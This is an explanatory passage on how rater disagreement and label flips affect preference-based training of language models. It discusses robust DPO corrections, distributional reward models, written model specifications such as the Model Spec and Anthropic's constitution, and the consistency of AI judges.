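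Differences of about half a point are fairly small on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation can be low even when experts nearly agree, if most of the responses are about equally good. But this doesn't explain the scores for "boundaries", which covered how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI. One expert gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 96% of those that another expert gave a 4.

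In interviews, the stricter expert wanted the AI to tell users that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion couldn't resolve such differences without making someone give up a reasonable clinical philosophy. That may be true of the underlying dispute, but the experts would probably agree on most of the labels once somebody chose a rule on whether the reminder is required.

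Hiring more experts would also help, at a price. The reliability of an average of *k* raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The intraclass correlation for one rater, *r*, was 0.269 overall in the study. At that level, a developer would need to average the ratings of about nine psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75, which usually counts as excellent. For boundaries, it would take 32. Jafari and colleagues object that an average of conflicting philosophies may match no expert's view. They would have experts state their approach before they begin rating, and send the most disputed cases for closer human review.

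The study doesn't show how stable the experts' ratings were, because each expert rated every response only once. The interviews suggest that much of the disagreement came from settled views, but some could have come from experts who would rate the same response differently another time. The expert who nearly always gave a 2 for boundaries would probably give the same ratings again, so weighting experts by self-consistency would give extra influence to the one who distinguished least between responses.

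### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows how often labels flip, the training method can allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the penalty that a model receives for each comparison:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded choice − e × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

Here *e* is the flip rate. With a flip rate of 0.15, the penalties in the first section's example change from 0.31 to 0.10 for a recorded choice of A, and from 1.31 to 1.53 for B. If the true choice is A, the recorded choice will be A 85% of the time and B 15%, so the average corrected penalty is 0.31, the same as without flips.

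The correction works only on average, so it needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis implies that the number of comparisons must grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Labels repeated in a retest | Flip rate | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 0.05 | 1.2 times |
| 74.5% | 0.15 | 2.0 times |
| 68% | 0.20 | 2.8 times |
| 58% | 0.30 | 6.3 times |
| 52% | 0.40 | 25 times |

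The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the comparisons at random. A separate program scored the reviews out of 1. The corrected method averaged 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO averaged 0.88. A method that simply treats every label as somewhat uncertain averaged 0.83.

The researchers assumed that 10% of the preference labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons were flipped. The corrected method improved Llama 2's win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. This is encouraging, but nobody had measured how often the raters contradicted themselves.

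The method assumes that every comparison is equally likely to flip. In the earlier painkiller example, uneven flips meant that the friendly overdose answer won 72.5% of its recorded comparisons, while the safe but technical answer won 66%. Correcting both figures with the average flip rate of 0.175 gives 85% and 75%, so the overdose answer still ranks first. Using separate flip rates, 0.05 for the overdose answer and 0.30 for the safe one, would recover their true win rates of 75% and 90%. To estimate such rates, a developer would need repeated judgements of each *kind* of comparison.

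A flip rate from a retest can also be too high to use in the correction. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for people wavering when two responses are close, and the correction is for errors beyond that. A developer who entered the full retest figure would count that wavering twice and make the model overconfident. Chowdhury and colleagues instead suggest choosing the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

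### Predicting a range of scores

Other researchers abandon the single score for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a judgement but isn't in the training data, such as who the rater was, which question they were answering, or the day of the week.

"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that an ordinary reward model handles hidden context, such as differences between raters that the model isn't shown, by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks each response by how often people would prefer it to the others, regardless of how strongly. In the paper's example, a chatbot for students can mention a grant for people on low incomes. Suppose this is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who have low incomes and −1 point to the rest,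 who find it annoying. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but the Borda count favours leaving it out because 80% of students would prefer that.

Their method gives each response an average score, μ, and a spread, σ. In one version, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If judgements of a response vary a lot with the hidden context, the model can learn a large spread for it. A cautious developer can then rank each response by a score near the bottom of its range, such as the one that only 1% of judgements would fall below.

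The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's data with the helpfulness and harm comparisons mixed together. They then tested whether the models preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
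| Range of scores, ranked by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since predicting a range didn't help by itself. An ordinary model trained only on the harm comparisons did better on this test (3.7%), though it was useless for judging helpfulness. So training two separate models may be simpler if a developer has recorded which question each rater answered. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked responses and didn't train a chatbot with them.

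Caution can also steer a model away from the answer most raters prefer. Suppose instructions for opening a locked door have an average score of 2 and a spread of 1.5, because some raters think of burglars. Advice to call a locksmith has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.3. The lowest 1% of scores fall below about −1.5 for the instructions and 0.3 for the locksmith advice, so the cautious model ranks the locksmith advice higher, even though most raters would rather have the instructions.

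Siththaranjan and colleagues' method is more flexible than assuming a single flip rate, but it takes repeated judgements from the same people to tell whether a wide range means that raters disagree with each other or with themselves.

### Writing the standard down

Developers can also reduce their reliance on raters' intuitions by writing rules for the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how the companies' models should behave. When OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use it as guidelines for the people who create its training data, much like prescriptive instructions. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement but includes a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to rank possible responses for training.

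Different judges should apply a ban on helping to build biological weapons in much the same way, because it leaves little to weigh up. A rule to balance a user's freedom against the risk to others doesn't settle the close calls. Even if the document uses the word "harm", a person or a model still has to decide what counts as harm in each case.

Written rules therefore shift some of the reliance on human judgement from raters to the people who write the rules. A few writers can spend weeks on a question that a hired rater answers in a minute, and critics can check the result. But the writers may also change their minds, and a mistake in a rule affects every judgement based on it. People interviewed about kidney patients sometimes revised a general principle when they considered a particular case, so rule writers should test their rules on concrete examples and return to the difficult examples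 a few weeks later.

### How steady are AI judges?

An AI judge can apply written rules to millions of responses without fatigue. If a developer keeps the same model and turns off random sampling, the judge will usually give the same answer to exactly the same input. This repeatability is only weak evidence that its judgements are stable, because a judge that always picked the first of two responses would also be perfectly repeatable, yet it would reverse every verdict if someone swapped their order.

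In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether an AI judge's verdict depends on the order in which it sees two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. That model is long out of date, so current judges may do much better, and a developer can easily run the same test on them. A common remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie.

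Rewording a question can also change a model's judgement. ChatGPT's moral advice varied in Krügel and colleagues' study, and in another study GPT-4.1 followed principles differently in general questions than in specific cases. A judge given a detailed set of rules might be steadier, but neither study tested one. Replacing the judge with a newer version can also change the standard, as happened with Perspective API's toxicity scores.

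Developers usually check an AI judge against human judgements, so human raters still influence the standard. Their flips lower the judge's measured accuracy, as they do for a reward model. If the raters all favour polite responses, a judge with the same bias will score better than one without it.
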